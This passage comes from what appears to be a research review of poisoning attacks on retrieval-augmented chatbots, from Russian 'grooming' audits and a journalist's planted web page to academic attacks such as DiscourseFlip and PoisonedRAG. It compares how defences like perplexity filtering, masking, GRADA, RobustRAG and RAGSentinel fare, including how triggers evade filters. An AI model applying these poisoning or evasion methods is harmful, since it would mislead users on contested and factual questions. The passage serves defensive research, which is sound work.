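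The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions that a chatbot can easily answer with no, such as whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. NewsGuard didn't publish its prompts, but Alyukov writes in an Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, that two thirds of them were either meant to provoke falsehoods or presented falsehoods as fact.

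The studies also differed in the claims and chatbots they tested. NewsGuard used 15 false stories, all spread by the network, and included smaller chatbots such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. Three of the 13 questions in the later study were about claims that major news outlets had already debunked at length.

Alyukov also objects that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation when they only urged caution. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard classed 33.5% of answers as repeating the claim, 48.2% as debunking it and 18.2% as inconclusive, so it can't have counted every cautious answer as disinformation. Nobody outside NewsGuard can tell which ones it did count without seeing the answers and the coding rules.

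Timing may also matter. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. By then the companies had had time to correct the answers, and press coverage had given search engines new pages debunking the claims.

Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users see disinformation, since both audits used only questions about known false claims. The 5% also comes from just 13 questions, and a different 13 might have given a noticeably different result.

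The chatbots differed in ways the average doesn't show. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, but it rarely supported a false claim. Only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim, so most of the false answers had no visible connection to the network.

### Gaps in coverage

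Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three broad questions, on subjects such as NATO forces in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network because they find no better sources, and they see little evidence of successful grooming.

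The observation is sound, but the two explanations don't exclude each other. A planted page is most likely to reach the generator when few other pages cover its topic, which is what defines a data void. Attackers can also create a void by inventing an event, which no newspaper will cover. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could exploit voids but think Pravda would concentrate on niche subjects if it were doing so. But a network that translates millions of articles might fill many voids without targeting them.

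*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that rates news sites, shows how much the choice of questions matters. GDI drew all its questions from data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers attributed the claim to Russian sources or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

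When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said yes, sometimes reported only that Russia claimed so, and sometimes found no evidence for it. An audit with one trial per question would have recorded only one of these answers.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain created a data void by making up a hot-dog-eating contest. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a page on his personal website about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, with himself in first place. He also made up some of the competitors. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude wasn't, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

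The page's effect on the answers is unusually clear because the contest existed only on that page. But Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for it. One page could hardly dominate answers about birth control or vegetarianism, where it would compete with thousands of others.

### Propaganda that needed no planting

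When auditors ask about the war in Ukraine more generally, most of the Russian sources they find are old and openly state-run. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, collected 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages. Only two links led to the Pravda network, but about 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. That share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A user who already leans one way may therefore get slanted sources even if no attacker has adapted a document to the question.

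The largest audit comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 44 of 4,531 such citations, or 1%, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The answers cited the Russian foreign ministry, Sputnik and the Russian encyclopedia Ruwiki far more often.

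These citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain them. Of the answers in Russian about history, language and national minorities, 54.3% included one. A more likely reason is that a search in Russian brings up large, established Russian sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found little difference between languages, but it didn't test Russian.

This audit is closer to the opinion experiments than the audits of false claims are. Whether Latvia discriminates against its Russian speakers is contested, and 80% of the answers to that question cited a source from the hostile category. When the researchers asked neutrally about minority-language rights, the share was 56.7%. The answers were generally factual, but they could still be slanted, as the experiments with true but one-sided documents showed. The audit measured which sources the answers cited,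 not which side they took.

A study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that language models responded more positively to questions about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think control over a country's media gives its government some influence over the models. This influence can come from ordinary publishing over many years.

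NPR ran a test with NewsGuard in July 2026, using 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The researchers asked a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative. Six chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They left the claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR's standard was lenient to search engines. A search passed if at least one relevant result on the first page didn't repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the results.

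In NewsGuard's 2025 test, the chatbots' debunking rate had been 48.2%. The improvement may be real, but the stories, questions and chatbots all changed between the two tests.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a study by Demos, a British think tank. The researchers took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned front group that poses as a human rights organisation, and asked five models about them in three languages. Of the 3,000 answers, about 52% rejected or debunked the claims, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In *Haversack of RAG*, the blogger flyingpenguin objects that the questions were leading and that the study doesn't show that Russia rigged the site for AI models.

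The table shows how little the headline percentages have in common.

| Audit | Questions about | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | False claims, asked neutrally | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | Answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
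| NPR | Recent false narratives from three states | Chatbot answers that failed to debunk the claim | about 25% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | Claims from one sanctioned site | Answers that legitimised or endorsed the claim | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claims that only Russian-aligned sites cover | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without caveats | about 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election, in Russian | Answers that cited hostile-state sources | 34.6% |

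Estimating how many people such answers reach requires knowing what people ask. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. It first multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, which gives a number of people, but it treats the result as a number of visits. Each later step adds another assumption, so the estimate indicates an order of magnitude at best.

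### Commercial optimisation

Businesses have a more obvious reason to influence AI answers, and they have built an industry around generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means rewriting a page so that AI search services are more likely to retrieve, use and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 companies that offer GEO.

*GEO* (2023), the paper that named generative engine optimization, reported that rewriting a source with standard techniques such as adding quotations could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%, and by up to 37% on Perplexity, a live AI search service. These are the best results, not typical ones. Visibility measures how prominently a source features in an answer, even if the answer disagrees with it.

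Much of the gain should disappear when everyone uses the same techniques. Suppose five sources each supply 20% of an answer. If one raises its share by 40%, it reaches 28% and the others fall to 18% each. If all five improve equally, each stays at 20%. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites experiments by Puerto and colleagues in which overall gains shrank as more documents adopted the same strategies. The paper's own method therefore chooses a combination of techniques to suit the competing documents.

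On a contested question, this competition would offer some protection if both sides optimised equally well, but an organised campaign would keep its advantage over scattered individual authors.

GEO studies also seldom establish that a live service would find the rewritten page on its own, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field. Success on one service may not carry over to another. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) found that four live AI search engines cited very few sources in common when given the same prompt.

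The survey also observes that helpful rewriting and manipulation both work by changing the text that the system reads. Demos worries that hostile states could adopt the industry's methods. Carl Miller, one of the study's authors, says it doesn't accuse GEO companies of waging information warfare for states.

### Getting a document into a real corpus

Attackers in the laboratory experiments could add or alter documents freely, but an attacker on the open web usually can't edit a newspaper's article. They would have to publish their own page or use a site that accepts outside contributions.

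Wikipedia could carry poisoned claims to chatbots. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia contributors steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. A chatbot that reads such an article may repeat a Pravda site's claim and cite only Wikipedia. How useful this is to an attacker depends on how long the edit stays up, which is unclear for edits of this kind. A service that crawls the page before the edit is removed may also keep a copy afterward.

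Forums are probably easier to add content to. Hannah Perry of Demos says that practitioners of generative engine optimization (GEO) already edit or add content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Grok cites individual posts on X, so anyone with an account can become a source. Maristany de las Casas found Grok quoting journalists from RT and influencers who spread RT's material. ChatGPT cited an RT article that a little-known Azerbaijani site had reposted, and listed it next to verified sources. A service that blocked RT's own address would still retrieve that copy.

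Unlike the laboratory retrievers, live services can also consider links and a site's reputation, and the companies can block sites or train their models to discount them. The Pravda network has published millions of articles but has a 1% share of hostile citations, which suggests that volume achieves little against such measures. But the network mostly copies other outlets, so its share may be low partly because search engines rank the originals higher. Germain's page shows that an unknown site can still get past these measures when it has no competing sources.

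Private collections, such as a company's internal library, may lack these protections, and public audits can't cover them. They are also closer in size to the collections used in the opinion experiments.

### How the companies responded

Companies have mostly questioned whether the audits resemble normal use. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context. OpenAI said that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. These objections to the headline rates are fair, but they matter less if an attacker chooses questions that few people ask.

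Microsoft no longer shows summaries for the questions on which its summaries had failed, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Such fixes probably don't affect other wordings of the same questions, and they prevent anyone from repeating the test.

OpenAI also pointed to its published rules for model behaviour, under which the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. This helps with factual questions, such as whether Ukraine bombed a monastery, but much less with policy questions, such as whether the state should ban something. Anthropic said that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or when a source has a particular viewpoint. The NATO centre's audit suggests that the four services it tested seldom do this. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

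### Cause, intent and optimised triggers

A citation is weak evidence that a document shaped the answer. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) describes a ChatGPT answer that linked to an article by the Foundation to Battle Injustice without directly quoting it. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Documents can also influence an answer without being cited. GDI noticed that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing any citations.

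To measure an effect, researchers need to know what the service would have answered without the planted text. GDI came closest to this comparison when it excluded 191 known sites from Claude's search results. Those sites turned up for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar in both conditions, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, and the claims may have reached Claude through sites not on the list. Still, finding a propaganda site in the search results is not enough to show that it caused the answer.

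In a better experiment, researchers would publish pages on a random half of a set of obscure topics and ask about all the topics many times, before and after publication. They could do this with harmless inventions like Germain's, but doing it with real political questions would slant the answers other people receive.

Intent is even harder to infer from answers. In September 2026 the NATO centre's director, Jānis Sārts, said that deliberate poisoning had most likely taken place around the Latvian election, as bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026) reported. One of his reasons was that a similar test in another country hadn't produced the same pattern. In the centre's November report, however, the researchers attributed the results mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. Answers in Russian about Sweden's election cited hostile sources 20.9% of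 the time, and the rate in Latvia hadn't risen as the vote approached, though a steady campaign that began years earlier would also have produced no rise.

None of the documented cases is known to have used the optimised triggers of the academic attacks. Germain wrote an ordinary web page, and the Pravda network copies articles in bulk. Demos researchers say that the Foundation to Battle Injustice surrounds its documents with technical details that make them more visible, but this sounds more like search optimisation than gradient-based text. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because auditors check which sites an answer cites and whether its claims are true, and could easily overlook a string of ten odd words at the end of a page.

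## Tests of general defences against poisoning

Most developers of RAG defences aimed to stop planted documents from making a system state a falsehood. The researchers who developed the opinion attacks later tested several of these defences on contested questions and found that they usually weakened the attacks without stopping them. Other defences rely on agreement among documents. Some of these have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees suit questions that have a correct answer.

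Each defence assumes that poisoned text differs from honest text in some particular way. Those assumptions fit false factual claims, such as a false statement about who runs a company, better than they fit opinions, such as an argument for over-the-counter birth control.

### Rewriting the question

An operator can have a language model paraphrase the user's question before retrieval. This helps if the attacker tuned a document to one wording. A document that contains the exact question about selling birth control over the counter loses some of its advantage when the retriever searches for something like "buying the pill without a prescription".

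In the *DiscourseFlip* experiments, Gong and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence against four attacks. The results without the defence match those for the political topics, so the test probably used those topics. ASV is given in hundredths of a step.

| Attack | ASV without paraphrasing | ASV with paraphrasing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscourseFlip | 19.05% | 14.64% | 23% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 10.23% | 6.41% | 37% |
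| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 5.89% | 3.89% | 34% |
| UniC-RAG | 4.25% | 1.77% | 58% |

DiscourseFlip kept about three quarters of its effect when the system rewrote the user's question before retrieval. Its documents have to match questions on many neighbouring subjects, so rewording one question makes little difference. Topic-FlipRAG's main results came from a system that already included this rewriting step as part of its LangChain set-up.

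In FlippedRAG's own test, paraphrasing the question cut ASV from 0.70 to 0.43 of a step, or 39%, which is hardly more than Topic-FlipRAG lost. FlippedRAG tunes its triggers to a single wording, so paraphrasing should weaken it more than the other attacks. But a good paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, so a retriever that works from meaning will still find many of the same documents.

### Filtering unnatural text

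A filter on the corpus can look for text that doesn't read like normal language. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it))

A text's perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of one in ten given the tokens before it, and 1,000 if each probability is one in a thousand. A perplexity filter relies on poison containing gibberish or out-of-place commands.

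Perplexity can help identify poisoned documents from some attacks. When Gong and colleagues measured the perplexity of poisoned ProCon documents for *Topic-FlipRAG*, Collision's documents stood out most. In the *DiscourseFlip* tests, UniC-RAG's documents stood out most because they contain injected instructions. Documents from Topic-FlipRAG, PAT and DiscourseFlip overlapped heavily in perplexity with honest ones, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would also remove many honest documents.

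Averaging over the whole document helps hide a short trigger. Suppose a document has 250 tokens with an average surprise (the negative logarithm in the formula) of 3.0, and the attacker replaces ten of them with trigger tokens that average 8.0. The document's average rises only to 3.2. A filter that scored short stretches separately would have a better chance of finding the trigger, but it would not flag a document that only makes an argument.

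PoisonedRAG's documents had almost normal perplexity in the *Topic-FlipRAG* test but unusually low perplexity in the *FlippedRAG* test. This is probably because the first test only added a question to an existing document, while the second used text written by a language model, which tends to be predictable. A filter could also reject documents that are too predictable, but this would penalise honest authors who used a language model.

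FlippedRAG also tested a spam detector that looks for overused query terms. At one setting, the detector flagged 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents, 25% of FlippedRAG's and 7% of the clean ones. On a topic with 27 clean passages and three altered by FlippedRAG, that setting would remove, on average, about two clean passages and less than one altered passage.

### Hiding words at random

Random masking targets poisoned documents that rank highly because of a few carefully chosen words, called the trigger. The system makes several copies of a text, replaces a random share of the tokens in each copy with a placeholder, and averages the copies' scores. At a mask rate of 30%, a ten-token trigger has only about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of remaining intact in a given copy. But a partly masked trigger may still raise the score, and edits spread throughout a document are harder to mask.

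The *Topic-FlipRAG* test averaged over three masked copies, with "opposing" as the target. At mask rates below 30%, the attack still raised the target side's share of the top three documents by more than 20 percentage points, compared with 25.6 points against Contriever in the main experiment. Higher rates weakened all the attacks but also damaged ordinary retrieval, because masking removes informative words from unpoisoned documents too.

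In the *DiscourseFlip* test, masking substantially weakened the other three attacks, including Topic-FlipRAG, but DiscourseFlip stayed about as strong at every mask rate. Gong and colleagues attribute this to DiscourseFlip's natural prose, which has no trigger for masking to break up.

### Reranking with a second model

Because a document tuned to one ranking model often does worse on another, an operator can have a second model rerank the candidates.

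For *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues retrieved documents with Contriever and reranked them with DPR. Reranking made most attacks slightly less effective. This is roughly what we would expect from the tests of single retrievers, where Topic-FlipRAG's gain was only about a quarter smaller against DPR than against Contriever. Even if DPR alone had determined the final order, reranking would probably have reduced the gain by no more than about a quarter. The adapted PoisonedRAG was less sensitive to reranking, and in the single-retriever tests it had done slightly better against DPR than against Contriever.

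The researchers measured only rankings in this test and their masking test, so neither test shows how its defence affects the model's answers under the Topic-FlipRAG attack.

Ordinary rerankers are also poorly suited to defending against poisoning, because they rank documents by relevance to the question, which attackers optimise for as well. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested two well-regarded reranking models against factual attacks and found that the attacks' success rates were largely unchanged.

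### GRADA's graph of similar documents

Zheng and colleagues designed GRADA to compare documents with each other as well as with the question. They observed that poisoned documents written to match a question often have little in common with unpoisoned documents that answer it.

GRADA retrieves twice as many documents as the generator needs, ten instead of five, and links each pair according to their similarity. One version of the method reduces the link if the documents resemble the question too closely:

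w(i, j) = max(sim(i, j) − α · [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

For example, with α = 0.25, two honest documents with a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.6 to the question get a link of 0.7 − 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.4. A false document that copies the question might have a similarity of 0.9 to the question but only 0.4 to an honest document, so their link is 0.4 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.025. A poisoned opinion document may resemble the honest documents as much as they resemble each other, in which case its link to each of them is also 0.4.

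The links determine each document's score s through repeated updates, as in PageRank:

s(i) = (1 − d)/n + d · Σ [w(i, j) / Σ w(j, k)] · s(j)

Here n is the number of candidates and d is 0.85. The outer sum runs over the documents j linked to i, and the inner sum runs over all documents linked to j. A document scores well if it has strong links to other high-scoring documents. The generator receives the five documents with the highest scores.

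GRADA worked well on factual questions. The version with the penalty cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 55.7% to 3% on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Zheng and colleagues used one poisoned document per question in these tests because the original attack's five documents fill the top five and always succeed. They argue that those five documents resemble one another, so a clustering step could merge them. Merging would be risky on a contested topic, where sincere articles on the same side also make similar points.

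The opinion results, again from Gong and colleagues, are weaker.

| Attack | Questions reached, without and with GRADA | ASV, without and with GRADA | Reduction in ASV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscourseFlip | 62.6%, 41.2% | 42.59%, 30.65% | 28% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 35.9%, 25.0% | 16.67%, 15.20% | 9% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 20.3%, 16.8% | 11.11%, 8.11% | 27% |
| UniC-RAG | 16.4%, 6.8% | 7.28%, 5.65% | 22% |

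Without a defence, the DiscourseFlip attack was more than twice as strong in this test as in the paraphrasing test, so the two tests can't show which defence is better.

With GRADA, Topic-FlipRAG's poisoned documents reached 30% fewer questions, but the answers' ASV fell by only 9%, or about 0.015 of a step, which could easily be noise. GRADA also changes which honest documents the generator reads, and if it prefers those with the most similar neighbours, it may favour the side with more documents. Running it on an unpoisoned corpus would show whether it introduces a slant itself.

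### Voting on the answer

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG as the first defence of its kind with a certified guarantee. RobustRAG is designed on the assumption that some poisoned passages will be retrieved. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the generator answer from each group alone, so one malicious passage can corrupt only one of the answers. One version counts the keywords in these answers and writes the final answer from the common ones. Another combines the generator's predictions for each next token across the groups.

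The guarantee covers one question at a time. If M scores a response r against a reference answer a, the defence guarantees a minimum quality τ when

M(r, a) ≥ τ for every response r that an attacker with k′ malicious passages can cause

RobustRAG's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can place the malicious passages anywhere in the ranking. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack and was certifiably correct under attack on 38%. The evaluation mainly tested cases with one malicious passage in ten. Xiang and colleagues say the problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

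The definition needs a reference answer, which a contested question doesn't have. Voting also behaves differently when honest passages disagree. If four passages correctly name a company's chief executive and one gives a false name, the correct name wins four to one, and an attacker would have to replace two of the correct passages with false ones to reverse the result. In the earlier example of two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document, replacing a single document was enough to break the tie, and voting would turn that small change into a clear winner.

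An operator could ask for a different guarantee, for example that replacing one passage can't change which side has the majority. That would hold when the passages are split four to one, but not when they are evenly split.

Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of their DiscourseFlip tests because they thought voting would amplify polarisation. FlippedRAG tested it in a system that read only three documents, and the results are better than this objection suggests. Under RobustRAG, 40% of the answers moved toward "supporting" when that was the target, and 47% moved toward "opposing" when that was the target. The paper stresses how high these rates still are, but ASV fell from about 0.7 of a step to 0.27 and 0.30, a drop of more than half. The test used only 30 questions, so the size of this improvement is uncertain. Lower ASV also doesn't show that the answers became more balanced, because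 a vote could make both the clean and the poisoned answers one-sided.

### Later defences that rely on agreement

TrustRAG, first released in January 2025, clusters the retrieved texts to find weakly supported documents and compares the evidence with the generator's own knowledge. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGSentinel* that this kind of comparison fails when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or when the poisoned text agrees with its existing beliefs. On a contested question, the model's knowledge includes its own leaning, so TrustRAG could replace the attacker's slant with the model's.

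ReliabilityRAG, from later in 2025, combines a consistent majority of the documents with signals of how reliable each one is. Xu and colleagues note that defences of this type often assume that malicious documents are a limited minority. A guarantee based on this assumption limits how much a few bad documents can influence an answer, but it doesn't ensure a fair balance among the remaining documents.

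RAGSentinel, from August 2026, looks for outliers in a model's internal representations. A separate encoder reads the question alone and then reads it again with each document p. The defence records how far the document moves the encoder's internal state h:

δ = h(q, p) − h(q)

The defence keeps the dimensions that respond most, limits unusually large movements and subtracts the average movement of all the documents, on the assumption that this average reflects their common topic. The remainder is each document's residual. The defence then finds the residuals' geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a minority of outliers can't pull far away. It scores each document by its distance from that point and from its nearest neighbours, then passes the best-scoring documents, at most half of the total, to the generator.

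Quan and colleagues prove that this selection contains no poison if three main assumptions and some numerical conditions hold. Poisoned documents must be fewer than half, honest residuals must lie close together, and every poisoned residual must be clearly separate from every honest one. One of the numerical conditions amounts to

Δ < r · (k − 2k′)/k

where Δ is the largest distance between two honest residuals, r is a lower bound on the length of their average, k is the number of documents and k′ is the number of poisoned ones. With one poisoned document in ten, Δ must be below 0.8r, and with four it must be below 0.2r.

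This condition is stricter than it looks. Because the defence subtracts the average, the ten residuals add up to zero, so with one poisoned document the average of the nine honest residuals is only one ninth as long as the poisoned one. Any two honest residuals must therefore be closer together than about 9% of the poisoned residual's length (0.8 ÷ 9), which is demanding even for factual questions. On a contested topic, an encoder that captures stance will probably place honest supporters and opponents too far apart to meet the condition, but one that ignores stance won't separate a poisoned argument from a sincere one.

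The next table comes from Quan and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then PoisonedRAG's success rate with one poisoned document in ten.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78%, 38% | 76%, 51% | 86%, 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67%, 6% | 55%, 23% | 79%, 6% |
| TrustRAG | 81%, 9% | 71%, 19% | 89%, 8% |
| RAGSentinel | 71%, 3% | 61%, 6% | 72%, 5% |

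All three defences work on factual questions. RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but with this generator it lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points when there was no attack. In a separate test of RAGSentinel with Mistral-7B, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one when four or more documents in ten were poisoned.

### Tracing poison after the event

An operator who misses a poisoned document can still look for it once an answer seems wrong. RAGForensics uses a language model to search the retrieved texts for those responsible for the suspicious answer. According to Xu and colleagues, *Who Taught the Lie?* scores how responsible each text is, using signals from the retrieval and the response. The operator can then remove the responsible texts, which protects future users but not those who have already read the answer.

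Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, point out that RAGForensics works only if someone already doubts the answer and knows which answer the attacker wanted. Their method, TRACE, screens the documents before the system answers. It uses the generator's gradients to find the words that most strongly push it toward generating "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur across several documents and pass a second check, TRACE raises an alarm.

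On factual questions with five poisoned documents each, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks when set to catch as many as possible, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. At a more balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean retrievals.

TRACE can raise a false alarm when honest documents agree with one another. The researchers assembled 17 sets of clean documents, each with at least three passages supporting the correct answer, and tested each set with three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 20 of the 51 tests (39%). The researchers acknowledge that the method detects recurring influence but can't determine whether the agreement behind it is malicious.

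This matters more for opinions. Sincere supporters of over-the-counter birth control all write about access and convenience, so the same influential words should recur even without an attack. The operator may also have no suspicious answer to trace, since an answer in favour is normal. If the operator does trace one, the responsible documents will probably include honest articles that take the same side. Tracing can show that a document influenced an answer, but whether the operator should remove it depends on who added it and why.

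### Why contested questions are harder to protect

The lack of a correct answer affects how defences work, as well as how they are evaluated. GRADA, RobustRAG and RAGSentinel all use the other retrieved documents as a substitute for the truth. This is reasonable when honest sources mostly agree about a fact. When they disagree, a document's distance from the majority is weak evidence of whether an attacker wrote it, and a defence that removes outliers may remove the strongest honest argument for the less common side.

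Poisoned documents get past filters for damaged text if they are fluent, and past fact-checkers if their claims are true. Masking and perplexity filtering should detect almost nothing in the untuned documents that Yang and colleagues injected, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The effect is also spread over many answers. If a system normally supports a proposition in 50% of its answers and an attack raises this to 60%, one supporting answer is very weak evidence of an attack, because it is only 1.2 times as likely in the poisoned system. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor would need about 200 independent answers if the normal rate were known exactly, or nearly 400 from each system when comparing two whose rates are unknown. DiscourseFlip makes detection harder, because the auditor must also work out which neighbouring questions to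 include in the sample.

Most research on defences has focused on known, individual targets. A survey by Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers sought a combined effect across unknown future questions or records. Only two of 56 defence papers offered protection against such effects, and both were about privacy. Xu and colleagues recommend relying less on whether a text looks abnormal and more on where it came from, how it affects different questions and whether it changes the answers.

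### The case for the defences

Zheng, Xiang, Quan and their colleagues all evaluated their defences mainly on factual tasks, and they never promised balanced opinions. The defences' weak results on opinions therefore don't show that an operator should leave them out of a system that answers factual questions.

The researchers who built Topic-FlipRAG, DiscourseFlip and FlippedRAG also chose the defences, their settings and the questions, and they had an interest in showing that their attacks survived. This doesn't make the results wrong, but someone trying to make a defence work might have tuned it to the corpus or combined it with others. The papers' conclusions are also sometimes more negative than their data support. Gong and colleagues call existing defences ineffective against DiscourseFlip, although paraphrasing and GRADA each removed about a quarter of its effect. If the two reductions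 were independent and carried over to the same questions, using both would leave about 55% of the effect (0.77 × 0.72), but the opinion papers tested the defences only one at a time.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers outside that group, tested 13 attacks and seven defences, but it did not cover opinions. Methods that try to detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most attacks, and methods that combine detection with other measures helped only partly.

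Adding more documents that contain the correct answers was simpler and worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. Extra unpoisoned documents wouldn't settle a contested question, but they would leave fewer of the top retrieval results for the attacker. The protection is limited, since DiscourseFlip still reached many questions in a corpus with about 17,000 passages per topic.

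## Tests of defences that act on stance

An operator can also act on stance directly, without identifying which documents are poisoned. Researchers have tested rewriting each retrieved document in neutral language, instructing the generator to stay neutral on a sensitive topic, and setting how many documents from each side the generator reads. Setting the number from each side worked far better than the alternatives, but its developers didn't test it against an attacker who had prepared for it.

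### Rewriting documents in neutral language

Gong and colleagues tested neutral rewriting against the four attacks in the DiscourseFlip experiments. In this defence, a language model rewrites each of the top-k documents to remove persuasive or emotional language while keeping the meaning and the facts, and the generator reads only the rewritten versions.

Rewriting documents neutrally almost completely stopped UniC-RAG, whose planted texts contain commands to the generator. The other three attacks lost little of their effect because they rely on arguments. For example, a document might call opposition to over-the-counter birth control absurd and point out that pharmacies stay open when clinics are closed. A neutral version drops the insult but keeps the point about opening hours, which still supports the attacker's side. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that a more objective tone barely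 changes how convincing a paragraph is to models.

Neutral rewriting can't add arguments that the retrieved documents leave out. A rewriting model could instead add counterarguments to each document, but the service would then be citing sources for claims they don't contain.

### Protecting a topic

Gong and colleagues based their second test on the protections that AI companies and search engines already apply to some sensitive subjects. The operator names a topic and gives the generator a standing instruction to stay neutral on it. Answers on other topics don't change.

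The instruction greatly weakened most of the attacks. DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its coverage and 45% of its ASV, because many of its target questions concern related subjects and don't trigger the safeguard. For example, if the operator protects the topic of an AI bubble, a question about Microsoft's shares can still get a slanted answer.

ASV measures the attack's remaining effect better than coverage does, because random changes inflate coverage. Gong and colleagues reasonably call the safeguard insufficient, but it cut DiscourseFlip's ASV by 55%, compared with 23% for paraphrasing and 28% for GRADA. The tests may not have used the same questions, however.

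The defence itself may also have caused some of the surviving effect, because a neutral answer counts as movement toward "supporting" if the original answer was opposing. If the researchers compared the protected system with clean answers from an unprotected one, some of the measured coverage comes from the defence.

An operator could extend the protection to neighbouring subjects, and Gong and colleagues recommend defences that do this automatically. But their topics averaged 146 subtopics each. Someone who asks whether Microsoft's spending on AI is paying off probably wants a judgement, and a system that stayed neutral on every subtopic would often be useless.

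### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues developed the third defence alongside their experiments with true but one-sided documents. It sits between the retriever and the generator and consists of a stance classifier, a quota and an added instruction.

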